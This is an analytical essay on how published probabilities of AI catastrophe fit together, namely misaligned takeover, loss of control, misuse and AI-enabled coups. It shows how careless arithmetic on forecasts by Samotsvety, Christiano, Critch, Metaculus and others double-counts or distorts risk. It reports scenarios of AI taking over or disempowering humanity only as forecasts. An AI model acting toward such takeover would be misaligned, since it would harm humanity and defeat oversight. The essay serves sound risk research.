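The 38% covers every AI catastrophe and the 25% covers only misaligned takeover, but the 13-point difference between them is not a valid estimate of the risk from misuse.

The 13-point difference would include more than misuse even if everything else matched. According to a footnote, the 38% covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, so it could include a nuclear war that AI helped to start by accident. The 38% also has no end date, while the 25% stops at 2100, so subtracting one from the other would count a misaligned takeover in 2120 as misuse.

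The difference in conditions matters more. The 38% is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, while the 25% includes futures in which nobody ever builds AGI. The chance of transformative AI arriving by 2100 is 81%. If a takeover requires that AI and is equally likely whenever it arrives, the chance of a takeover given arrival is 25 ÷ 81, or 31%. Other differences then account for 7 of the original 13 points, and any takeovers after 2100 would reduce that further.

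Samotsvety's method of combining forecasts can also distort the difference between two probabilities. For each question, the group removed the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, where the odds of a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p). Suppose one forecaster gives 10% for takeover and 20% for all AI catastrophes, while another gives 50% and 60%, so both believe that other catastrophes add 10 percentage points. The geometric mean of their odds is 0.333 for takeover and 0.612 for all catastrophes. These convert back to 25% and 38%, a difference of 13 points instead of 10.

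To measure misuse, Samotsvety would have had to ask about it directly, or ask both questions with the same deadline and condition, subtract one answer from the other for each forecaster, and then combine the differences.

### Parts that add up to a total

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, published a more convenient set of figures in 2023. Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. The total has three parts, so converting them is easy:

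| Outcome | Share of all futures | Share of futures without an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | – |
| Extinction for other reasons | 9% | 11.5% |
| Other irreversible failure | 15% | 19.2% |
| None of these | 54% | 69.2% |

The first three figures in the middle column are first-event probabilities, since they add up to the stated total without overlapping. The last column divides each figure by 78%, the probability of escaping a takeover. Under the same belief, failures other than takeover therefore have a probability of 24% unconditionally and about 31% conditional on escaping a takeover.

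Christiano's 9% covers causes such as more destructive war and terrorism. The 15% covers a permanent dystopia, but also people driving themselves crazy or making unwise commitments. Neither number is a probability of misuse, which could account for any amount up to the combined 24%. Christiano would not describe all of this risk as "from AI", because some of these disasters would come from other technologies that AI had helped people develop faster.

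In the post, Christiano gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, 22% for takeover and 46% for any irreversible failure. Takeovers in which most people die account for half of the 22% or slightly more. Having several figures made it easy to quote the wrong one. One reader, whose own estimate was 80–90%, replied that they had thought Christiano's number was closer to 20% than 50%, but the post has figures close to both.

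Christiano also told readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and said that the same belief might come out as 33% one day and 66% another. The gap between 24% and 31% is well within that margin. A condition about effort makes a bigger difference. In a follow-up comment, Christiano put the chance that an AI built by humans takes over at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% in the original post, which allowed for realistic efforts. (The other 7 points of the 22% are for takeovers by later AIs that other AIs have built.)

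Another reply to Christiano contains an instructive calculation. Its writer estimated that, between solving alignment and an AI takeover, there was a 60% chance that alignment would come first and a 40% chance that takeover would. The writer added a 10% chance of a misuse catastrophe and a 33% chance that events would fit none of these categories. The resulting totals were 24% for takeover and 31% for doom of either kind. These match the following sums:

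- Takeover: 67% × 90% × 40% = 24.1%.
- Misuse: 67% × 10% = 6.7%.

So the 10% for misuse is about 7% of all futures. The factor of 90% also means that takeover can happen only if misuse has not, which treats misuse as the earlier danger. If the order were reversed, takeover would be 26.8% and misuse would be 4.0%, about two fifths lower, while the total would still be 31%. The writer may not have chosen the order consciously.

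In September 2026, on joining OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it "without more robust alignment" (quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). He gave no probability, and the statement does not update the 22% because it assumes that superintelligence arrives and that alignment methods have not improved enough.

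### Two meanings of "additional"

Some authors describe a second danger as an "additional" risk, which can mean either an added share of all possible futures or a probability conditional on surviving the first danger.

In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch estimated a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out as a result. He gave an "additional 50% chance" that humanity survives this stage but gradually cedes control of the Earth to AGI, as industries that serve machines replace those that serve people. The total is 85%. When a commenter asked whether the two scenarios overlapped, Critch said they did not, because extinction that follows from loss of control counts towards the 35% even if it comes about through industrial change. The 50% is therefore a first-event probability. Conditional on surviving the first stage, the risk is 50 ÷ 65, or about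 77%.

Much like Ord, Critch dates these catastrophes by when extinction becomes inevitable. He places 28 of the 35 percentage points before 2030. Of the 50%, he places 40 points between 2030 and 2040, although the last people might not die until 2050.

It is debatable whether the second scenario counts as misuse. Critch expects a small but powerful minority to accept the replacement of humanity by machines. This resembles misuse because the AI may be obeying those people, with fatal results. But some of them would only be chasing profits or short-term goals, with no wish to harm anyone. If the 50% counts as misuse, then misuse is the larger danger in Critch's forecast; otherwise, it could be almost nothing.

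Scott Alexander used "additional" in the other sense in *My AI Opinions*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He defines a point of no return, after which humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not eliminate humanity, he sees "an additional 30% chance" that it permanently loses much of its potential in some other way, such as through partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, an engineered pathogen or nuclear war.

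Because the sentence begins with "if", the 30% applies only to the 80% of futures that avoid the first outcome, so it amounts to 24% of all futures. Adding that to the 20% for the first outcome gives a total of 44%. Adding the 30% directly would give 50%, which is too high.

Alexander nevertheless states his p(doom) as 20%. Next to Christiano's 46%, this looks like a large disagreement, but the underlying figures are almost the same:

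| | Christiano, 2023 | Alexander, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, or AI that wants to eliminate humanity | 22% | 20% |
| Other permanent failures, as a share of all futures | 24% | 24% |
| Other permanent failures, if the first outcome does not happen | 31% | 30% |
| Total | 46% | 44% |
| Figure given for the overall danger | 46% | 20% |

The match is not perfect. Christiano's 22% includes takeovers that leave most people alive, and Alexander counts some partly misaligned AIs in the second row. Alexander also thinks a dictatorship would probably be tolerable for most people, which may be why he leaves the second row out of his p(doom). Even so, most of the gap between 46% and 20% comes from what each author counted.

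Alexander's 20% also has an easily missed survival condition. It concerns what the first AIs to pass the point of no return will want, so it assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war, prevents people from building them. In a footnote to his forecasts of AI's arrival, he explicitly assumes "nothing catastrophic like a nuclear war" and no international pause in AI research. If there were a 5% chance of such a catastrophe happening first, the unconditional probability would be 19%.

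Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. He considers multiplying his 20% p(doom) by the 60% chance of no pause, which would lower it to 12%, but decides against it, mainly because a pause would postpone most of the danger without removing it. Multiplying by the chance of no pause, as one would by the chance of no earlier catastrophe, would be correct only if a pause made AI permanently safe.

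### Misuse and misalignment with no stated total

Other authors give a figure for each danger but do not say how the two fit together. A 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book behind the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, argues that its case for near-certain doom is far too confident. The reviewer puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, which comes from five steps:

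| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% |
| Better alignment methods also fail | 30% |
| No warning leads people to shut the AI down | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |
| **All five** | **2.6%** |

Each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed, as the multiplication requires. The reviewer then gives about an 8% chance that AI will be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment "in other ways" in the near future. By these estimates, other AI-caused disasters are three times as likely as disasters from misalignment, the reverse of the usual ranking.

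The review does not specify whether the 8% for misuse assumes that humanity has escaped misaligned AI, but the two readings differ little because the figure for misalignment is small. If the 8% is a share of all futures, it becomes 8.2% of those in which humanity escapes misaligned AI. If it already applies only to those futures, it is 7.8% of all futures. In Critch's forecast, by contrast, reading the 50% as conditional on survival would reduce it to 32.5% of all futures.

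Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups at the research organisation Forethought, gives the clearest recent figures for one kind of misuse. In such a coup, a few people use AI to seize power illegally, for instance by making a robot army loyal to themselves. In an interview for Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025), Davidson guessed that the risk in the United States over the next thirty years was about 10%. The transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* puts the risk of a coup from existing political trends, "ignoring AI", at around 2%. This is close to a stand-alone probability. Asked about the next five years, Davidson would not rule out a coup but gave no number.

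A few weeks later, in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), he repeated the 10% estimate for the United States, called it "very made up", and said it was also roughly his probability of an AI takeover. He suggested that a coup might require two uncertain steps, each with about a 40% chance of success. That gives 16%, which he treated as roughly similar to 10%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, since either a company's leaders or the head of state could attempt a coup, and perhaps the two risks should be added.

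The 10% estimate of coup risk has no survival condition in either interview. If it were conditional on no earlier AI takeover, the unconditional risk would be 9%. That one-point difference matters little for a number that its author describes as made up.

A coup in one country is not necessarily an existential catastrophe, because it might be reversed or might leave the rest of the world free. It also does not prevent a later AI takeover, so the two 10% figures can overlap, and the risk of at least one of these events may be below 20%.

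A coup could also change the risk of takeover. Its leaders would have to rely on AI that could keep power for itself. If the AI handed power to them, that would be some evidence that alignment was working, and a takeover would look less likely. But a misaligned AI might keep a human leader in place only while that was useful. Converting Davidson's figures properly would require the chance of a takeover after a successful coup, which could be far from 10%.

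### One figure for every kind of doom

The figures that reach the news are usually totals. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" at 10–25%. In 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Neither wording separates misuse from misalignment, sets a deadline or defines how bad the outcome would have to be.

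Amodei's upper figure happens to equal Samotsvety's 25% for misaligned takeover, but it is not limited to misalignment. If Amodei thought misuse and misalignment equally likely, his 25% would mean 12.5% for each. From the 25% total, a reader can infer only that the probability of misuse is at most 25%, whether as a share of all futures or given survival.

Other prominent estimates define the outcome more precisely but also leave out the cause. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found modern AI, has given a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, while describing such numbers as "gut feeling". In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within the next decade at over 10%, Axios reported. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within a decade, so it implies a more urgent danger than Hinton's, even though the percentages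 are similar.

A precise total can have the same problem. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a forum post from 2026, starts with eleven reasons why doom might not happen, such as slow progress towards AGI or successful alignment. The author estimates how likely each is to hold and arrives at a 42.22% chance of doom. Most misuse would enter the calculation through one of the eleven, that people would live in peace once they had aligned AI. The author broadly accepts this reason, so the 42.22% probably comes mostly from misalignment.

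The author then gives 60% of the weight to superforecasters, who in a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050:

0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%.

The two inputs describe different events. The superforecasters estimated the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity, which need not be doom. This mismatch has almost no effect, since replacing their 0.88% with zero would still give 16.9%. The weight on their estimate matters far more. At last year's 80%, the result would have been 9.1%.

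The same survey updates the forecasts from the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 rose slightly, from 2.13% in 2022 to 2.4% in 2026, a period of rapid progress in AI.

### The estimates side by side

In the table below, "total" means a single figure for several causes combined. The last column shows where an author gave no condition and did not explain how the dangers relate to each other.

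| Source | Date of estimate | Event and deadline | Figure | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | Conditional on no catastrophe before APS systems |
| Samotsvety | 2022 | Any existential catastrophe from AI, no deadline | 38% | Total, conditional on AGI by 2070 |
| Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover, mostly within ten years of powerful AI | 22% | First-event |
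| Christiano | 2023 | Other irreversible failure within ten years of powerful AI | 24% | First-event; 31% given no takeover |
| Critch | 2024 | Extinction after loss of control, mostly decided by 2030 | 35% | First-event |
| Critch | 2024 | Extinction after gradual loss of the economy to AI, mostly decided by 2040 | 50% | First-event; 77% given survival of the first stage |
| Review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2025 | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, no deadline | 2.6% | Unconditional |
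| Review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2025 | Extinction or disempowerment through other uses of AI, "near future" | About 8% | No condition stated |
| Davidson | 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the United States within thirty years | About 10% | No condition stated; not always existential |
| Davidson | 2025 | AI takeover, no deadline | About 10% | No condition stated |
| Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly", no deadline | 25% | Total |
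| Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | First AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | 20% | Conditional on reaching that point |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | Other permanent loss of human potential, no deadline | 30% | Conditional on AI not eliminating humanity; 24% of all futures |
| Hubinger | 2026 | Human extinction within ten years | Over 10% | Total |
| *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* | 2026 | Doom from AI, by about 2050 | 17.42% | Total, averaged with superforecasters |

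## How combining unlike figures counts the same risk twice

The estimates in that table measure different things, so readers cannot add them up to get one figure for the danger from AI. Subtracting one of Samotsvety's forecasts from the other gave a misleading figure for misuse, and adding or multiplying unlike figures can be just as misleading.

### Three ways to get the total wrong

Suppose a forecaster gives misalignment a 40% chance of causing the first catastrophe, and misuse a 25% chance of causing one if misalignment has not. The 25% applies only to the 60% of futures in which misalignment has not caused a catastrophe, so misuse adds 15 points and the total is 55%. Simply adding the two figures gives 65%, which is 10 points too high because it also applies the 25% to the futures in which misalignment has already caused a catastrophe. The excess is always the product of the two figures,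 here 40% × 25%.

The opposite mistake is to allow for survival twice. Suppose the forecaster had published 15% for misuse, its first-event probability. A reader who knows that misalignment might happen first could multiply this by 60%, get 9%, and report a total of 49%, which is 6 points too low. Only someone who has learnt about competing risks is likely to make this mistake. Froolow's simulation allows for survival twice with some of the survey answers.

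Adding two risk estimates counts an event twice if both include it, regardless of when it happens. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and engineered pathogens have a 6% chance, and that 4 percentage points of each figure are the same event, an attack by terrorists who used AI to design a pathogen. The figures add up to 16%, but the chance of a catastrophe is only 12%. Multiplying the chances of surviving each danger, as if the two were independent, implies a 15.4% risk, which is still too high because it treats much of the shared risk as two separate events. Correcting the total requires the size of the overlap, which can't be worked out from the two figures alone. Without it, the total could be anything from 10% to 16%.

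### A calculation built on Metaculus forecasts

An entry to the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, for which Froolow also wrote, shows how hard these mistakes are to avoid. It compares "loss of control", in which people cannot limit, steer or stop what an AI does, with every other kind of AGI catastrophe. The calculation runs as follows:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
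| Global catastrophe by 2100 | Metaculus forecast | 38% |
| AI's share of such catastrophes | Metaculus forecast | 46% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 38% × 46% | 17% |
| The same, given AGI by 2070 | 17% ÷ 65% | 26% |
| Permanent catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 26% × 22% | 5.7% |
| Any other permanent AGI catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 26% × 23% | 6.0% |

The 38% comes from a question Tamay (2018) put to Metaculus users, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, which counts only a fall within a five-year period. The 46% comes from a companion question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* about whether an AI failure would be the cause of a global catastrophe, assuming one occurs.

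Multiplying the total risk by a cause's share given catastrophe is correct here, because it gives the probability that this cause produces the first catastrophe. The difficulty is in the inputs, since the population can fall by a tenth more than once. As a reader commented on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post by the creator of the series, a nuclear war in 2030 would not rule out an engineered pandemic in 2060. So the 17% is the chance that AI causes one particular catastrophe, presumably the first, and the chance that AI causes one at some point this century could be higher.

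The shares do not add up to 100% either. These are the latest available forecasts for all seven causes in the series, though they date from different months:

| Cause, given a global catastrophe | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI | 25% |
| Biotechnology | 23% |
| Nuclear war | 22% |
| Other risks | 20.6% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% |
| Natural pandemics | 9% |
| Nanotechnology | 3% |
| Sum | 112.6% |

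Another tally of the seven shares came to 132%. The excess over 100% might not come from double counting, since different people answer each question. Only 33 people had answered the question on "other risks" that Tamay (2021) added, against 468 for the AI question. But a terrorist attack using an AI-designed pathogen could also count twice, as an AI failure and under Metaculus' biotechnology question. If the shares also added up to 132% in May 2023, scaling them down to total 100% would cut AI's share from 46% to 35%, and the 17% to 13%.

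The forecasts have also changed considerably. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a later forum post, repeats the multiplication with 33% for a catastrophe and 40% for AI's share and gets 13.2%. Using the August 2025 figure of 35% for a catastrophe and the latest figure of 25% for AI's share gives about 9%. Individual forecasters differ by much more than this. When the post appeared, the middle half of them ranged from 14% to 52% for a catastrophe and from 15% to 75% for AI's share. Multiplying the two low ends gives 2%, and multiplying the two high ends gives 39%.

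Metaculus also calculates a forecast that gives more weight to users with good track records. In September 2023 that forecast gave a 6.16% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, about a third of the figure derived in the contest entry four months earlier.

### Dividing by the chance of AGI

The entry next converts the 17% into a probability conditional on AGI by 2070. The correct formula is

P(AI catastrophe, given AGI) = P(AI catastrophe and AGI) ÷ P(AGI).

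The entry divides all 17 points by 65, which assumes that AI causes a catastrophe this century only if AGI arrives by 2070. But AI that falls short of AGI might cause one, or AGI might arrive in 2080 and cause one in 2090. If 3 of the 17 points came from futures without AGI by 2070, the result would be 14 ÷ 65, or 22%.

The 65% comes from researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines, and the entry treats it as a minimum. If the chance of AGI by 2070 were 90%, the result would fall from 26% to 19%. The division also combines the Metaculus users' 17% with a chance of AGI they may not share. Users who thought AGI nearly certain by 2070 would already have included almost all of its danger in their 17%, leaving little to adjust. Correcting either problem would lower the result, so 26% is the most that a starting figure of 17% can support.

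### Whether 22% and 23% can be added

To divide up the 26%, the entry's writers sorted AGI catastrophes into 16 groups, according to how intense competition was, how fast AI improved, whether one system or several came to dominate, and whether AI was aligned. They estimated how likely each group was, how often it would involve loss of control, and how often the damage would be permanent. Added up over all the groups, their estimates give these shares of AGI-related catastrophes:

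| | Loss of control | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 22% | 23% | 45% |
| Recoverable | 13% | 42% | 55% |
| Total | 35% | 65% | 100% |

The 22% and 23% can be added because both are shares of the same set of catastrophes, and no catastrophe falls into more than one cell. Mixed cases count as loss of control, such as a nuclear war that results from a misaligned AI corrupting public information. The 5.7% and 6.0% can also be added, for a total of 11.7%, because both assume AGI by 2070.

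However, the entry's notation can mislead readers. It labels the 22% "p(existential catastrophe | LoC)", which would normally mean the chance of permanent damage given that people have lost control. According to the table, that chance is 22 ÷ 35, or 63%, and the equivalent for other catastrophes is 23 ÷ 65, or 35%. A reader who took the labels literally would multiply the 22% by the 35% chance of losing control and the 23% by 65%, add the results, and conclude that only 23% of AGI catastrophes are permanent. The true figure is 45%, the sum of the 22% and 23%, because both already account for how often each kind of catastrophe occurs.

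The 6.0% in the "other" column covers more than misuse. The paper places 64% of the catastrophes in worlds with misaligned AI but counts only 35% as loss of control, so at least 29% happen in those worlds but count as "other". The column also includes competition gradually eroding human values, which requires no malicious person.

It is less clear that Metaculus users meant the same thing by an AI catastrophe. The entry counts nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely, but a forecaster might well have put these under biotechnology or Metaculus' nuclear war question. In the extreme case, users meant only loss of control when they gave AI 46%. The permanent risk from loss of control would then be 26% × 63%, or 16%, nearly three times the entry's 5.7%. Adding the nuclear and biotechnology forecasts to the entry's total could count the same wars and pandemics twice.

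The Metaculus figures multiply both columns by the same amount, so none of them affects the comparison the writers cared about. The conclusion that other catastrophes are about as dangerous as loss of control depends on the writers' own estimates for the 16 groups.

The entry also reports that its total, 11.7%, agrees with Metaculus, but only the entry's figure is conditional on AGI. The Metaculus figure is 12%, which is 17% multiplied by the 68% chance, from another question in the series, that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95%. Conditional on AGI, the Metaculus figure is 26% × 68%, or 18%, about one and a half times the entry's total.

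### How epidemiologists divide deaths among overlapping causes

Epidemiologists have a standard measure for causes that overlap, the population attributable fraction, which is the proportion of deaths that would not have happened without a given risk factor. Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) illustrates it with five imaginary people who died. Three of them would have lived without hepatitis C, so its attributable fraction is 60%. The fraction for smoking is also 60%. Four would have lived if both factors had been absent, so the combined fraction is 80%, not the 120% that adding the two would give. The sum is too high because it counts at least two people twice, since removing either factor alone would have saved them.

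Subtraction fails for the same reason. Our World in Data points out that if two risk factors have fractions of 50% and 30%, unknown causes do not necessarily explain the other 20%.

The fractions attributed to two risk factors can add up to too much even if nobody has both. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk of cancer and a different 30% have one that triples it. For every 100 cancers that would happen anyway, the first exposure adds 20 and the second adds 60, so together they cause 80 out of 180, or about 44%. The usual formula attributes 16.7% of cancers to the first and 37.5% to the second, a sum of 54.2%, because it divides the 20 by 120 and the 60 by 160, leaving the other exposure's cases out of each total. Adding shares of AI risk causes the same error if each share is a fraction of a different total.

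In 1995 Eide and Gefeller proposed a method that makes the shares of disease attributed to each risk factor add up to the combined total. An analyst removes the risk factors from the calculation one at a time and attributes to each the further fall in disease, called its sequential attributable fraction. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) describes one of Eide and Gefeller's examples, in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together accounted for 51.2%. The method therefore attributed the remaining 10.0% to dust.

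If dust had been removed first, its fraction could have been larger. Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, show how much the order matters, using seven risk factors for heart disease in a survey of 2,217 Americans aged 40 or over. The simplest formula gave fractions that added up to 259.8%, whereas the sequential fractions added up to 90.3% in any order. The fraction for diabetes was 11.0% when they removed it first, 1.3% when they removed it last, and 5.4% on average over all 5,040 possible orders.

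The same method works for the example with independent risks of 80% from misalignment and 50% from misuse, where the total is 90%:

| Order of removal | Credited to misalignment | Credited to misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, then misalignment | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| Misalignment, then misuse | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| Average of the two orders | 60% | 30% | 90% |

The first row matches the first-event probabilities when misalignment comes first, because removing the later danger first prevents only the catastrophes it would actually have caused. The average divides the 40 futures in which either danger would have been enough equally between the two. This is a reasonable way to share out responsibility, but the averages of 60% and 30% are not forecasts, because they are not the probabilities of any event. Calculating them also requires the stand-alone probabilities, which are partly guesswork.

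Removing one cause can also change the others. For example, solving alignment might change the risk of misuse. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) estimate that ten risk factors together account for 88.6% of the strokes they studied. The average fraction of strokes attributed to physical inactivity was 16.5% when they considered only its direct effect on stroke, and 19.5% when they also included its effects on other risk factors, such as blood pressure.

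### What a usable estimate has to state

Under its chart of deaths by risk factor, Our World in Data prints a note that the factors are not mutually exclusive. That one line prevents most misreadings. An estimate of AI risk needs a little more:

- The event. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum thread, contrasts a 0.3% Metaculus forecast of human extinction before 2100 with 12.16% for a population fall of more than 95%, derived from the Ragnarök questions. These look contradictory, but a 95% fall would leave about 400 million people alive. Someone could hold both views by believing that such a fall leads to extinction by 2100 only about one time in forty.
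- The deadline, and the date of the estimate. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gives AI a 3.39% chance of causing near-extinction, but puts the chance from all causes at about 1.9%. The author had updated the rows in September 2023 and apparently left the total as it was in 2022.
- The condition, if there is one. "Given AGI by 2070" and "if misalignment has not already caused a catastrophe" are different conditions, and an estimate can have both.
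- The order of the dangers. A figure conditional on survival has to name the dangers that people have survived, and a first-event figure has to explain how it dates a slow catastrophe.
- The treatment of joint causes. One Metaculus question quoted in *Probability of AI-caused disaster* counts events that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" AI. The Ragnarök question counts those "resulting principally from" it. A catastrophe can have several "but for" causes, so figures on that basis can add up to more than the total, like attributable fractions. It should have only one principal cause.

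Sienicki and Sienicki provide a good model for part of this in their October 2026 paper. They define C as a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and E as the occurrence of at least one permanent loss, whether extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment. Q is the chance of avoiding every such loss if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The two terms can be added because every future either contains C or does not. The formula holds whether or not the causes are independent, but it requires the same definitions and deadline throughout.

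The last term covers losses that involve no such catastrophe, such as people gradually and permanently handing over control. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that dropping this term means assuming its probability is zero. The contest entry drops it because it starts from events in which the population falls by a tenth, so its 11.7% is the first term alone, 26% × 45%. This leaves out a dictator who takes permanent control without mass killing, even though the entry lists stable totalitarianism among its AI catastrophes. If such takeovers had a 5% chance, given AGI by 2070, the total would be 16.7%.

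Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against comparing values of Q, the chance that a catastrophe is permanent, on their own. Suppose 20 futures in 100 contain a catastrophe and 10 of those end in permanent loss. New safeguards then prevent 8 of the recoverable catastrophes and 1 of the permanent ones. Q rises from 50% to 82% (9 out of 11), although the world has become safer.

They treat misuse and misalignment as overlapping pathways, do not separate them in their partition, and give no probability for either. A forecaster who wants figures for each can list joint causes in a separate row so that the sum stays correct. In the earlier example, the rows would be 6% for AI without an engineered pathogen, 2% for an engineered pathogen without AI, and 4% for both, for a total of 12%.

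The forecaster with the 40% and 25% figures could give a full statement in a few sentences: "By 2100, misalignment has a 40% chance of causing the first existential catastrophe and misuse has a 15% chance. If misalignment does not cause one, misuse has a 25% chance of doing so. I count a catastrophe as misuse if people were still directing the AI when the loss became permanent. I include no other dangers."

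### Checks that a survey could build in

A survey can catch many of these problems while respondents are still answering. The simplest check is to ask the same person for the total and each part. If one person had given both answers behind the negative remainder in Grace and colleagues' survey, its software could have flagged the conflict immediately.

A disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so the higher toll should never be given the higher probability. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports that traders on the prediction market Manifold at one point gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, but only a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. The gap is trivial, but it shows that estimates from separate questions can contradict each other even when the questions are worded almost identically.

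Researchers can check whether survey respondents have noticed a survival condition by asking about misuse twice, once across all futures and once given that misalignment has not caused a catastrophe. Someone who answers 40% for misalignment and 25% for misuse given survival should answer 15% for misuse overall. If they answer 25% both times, they have probably overlooked the condition.

Overlaps are harder to detect from numbers alone. It would help if the organisers described a few mixed cases, such as terrorists releasing a pathogen they designed with AI, and asked respondents which category each belongs in. If respondents disagree, the organisers can add a category for joint causes before collecting any probabilities.

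When a respondent's answers conflict, researchers should point out the conflict, let the respondent revise, and publish both the original and revised answers. Automatic rescaling makes the totals consistent but assumes that every answer was too high by the same proportion. A respondent whose shares add up to 130% may have counted one kind of catastrophe twice and judged all the others correctly.

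## When misuse looks negligible, and whether it is

A forecaster can pass all of these checks and still publish a figure for misuse that looks dismissive. This is most likely when the forecaster expects misalignment to cause a catastrophe first, which leaves little probability for misuse even if misuse would be likely in a world that survived misalignment. Some pessimists about alignment also argue that nobody will be able to misuse the most powerful AI. Their figure for misuse is small because they think misuse itself is unlikely, and they could be wrong about that.

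### One belief about misuse, three figures

Suppose three forecasters agree that misuse has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if humanity survives misalignment. They all expect the danger from misalignment to come first, and disagree only about how large that danger is.

| | Optimist | Undecided | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Misuse, conditional on survival | 20% | 20% | 20% |
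| Misuse, first-event | 19% | 10% | 1% |
| Total risk | 24% | 60% | 96% |
| Misuse as a share of catastrophes | 79% | 17% | 1% |

The optimist's first-event probability for misuse is 19 times the pessimist's. A reader who saw only that row would conclude that the pessimist hardly worries about misuse, but all three would give the same answer about a world that had survived misalignment. (Kauk's 0% for malicious use had another cause, since each language model could name only one danger.)

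The pessimist's 1% also depends on the order of the dangers. If misuse comes first, it causes a catastrophe in 20% of futures, and misalignment does so in 95% of the remaining 80%, or 76% of all futures. The dangers could also act over the same period, and the middle row below assumes that they do, that they are independent with constant hazards, and that their probabilities would be 95% for misalignment and 20% for misuse if each were the only danger.

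| Order | Misalignment | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment first | 95% | 1% | 96% |
| Both at once | 89.3% | 6.7% | 96% |
| Misuse first | 76% | 20% | 96% |

Changing the order would raise the optimist's figure for misuse only from 19% to 20%. A pessimist who publishes 1% without stating the order has left out the assumption that most affects that figure.

### Why some pessimists think nobody could misuse a superintelligence

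The argument that misuse requires alignment comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

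MIRI's *The Problem* explains why this would also frustrate anyone who wanted to misuse a superintelligence, an AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. It distinguishes outer alignment, choosing the right goal for an AI, from inner alignment, getting any particular goal into the AI at all, and treats inner alignment as the more fundamental problem. It argues that developers cannot yet cause even a "be careful what you wish for" catastrophe, because they are nowhere near being able to "make wishes" with a superintelligence. The passage concerns well-meant goals that turn out badly, but a dictator's wish for permanent power would fail for the same reason. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively soon.

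Others make the same point about particular people who might want control. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, consider a project in which the US government races to build superintelligence. They think the government could use the AI to dominate other countries if the AI was "miraculously" aligned to its developers' intentions. In a 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that as few as ten AI minds could come to decide almost everything. He said that "right now, nobody" gets to choose those minds' values, because alignment is still unsolved.

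In the forum post *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares, writing as So8res, addressed misuse directly and put the chance of ruin from AGI "in our lifetimes" at over 90%. He listed many conditions that people would have to meet to avoid it. For example, researchers must foresee every lethal problem in time to solve it, and their organisation must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones and avoid leaking its technology.

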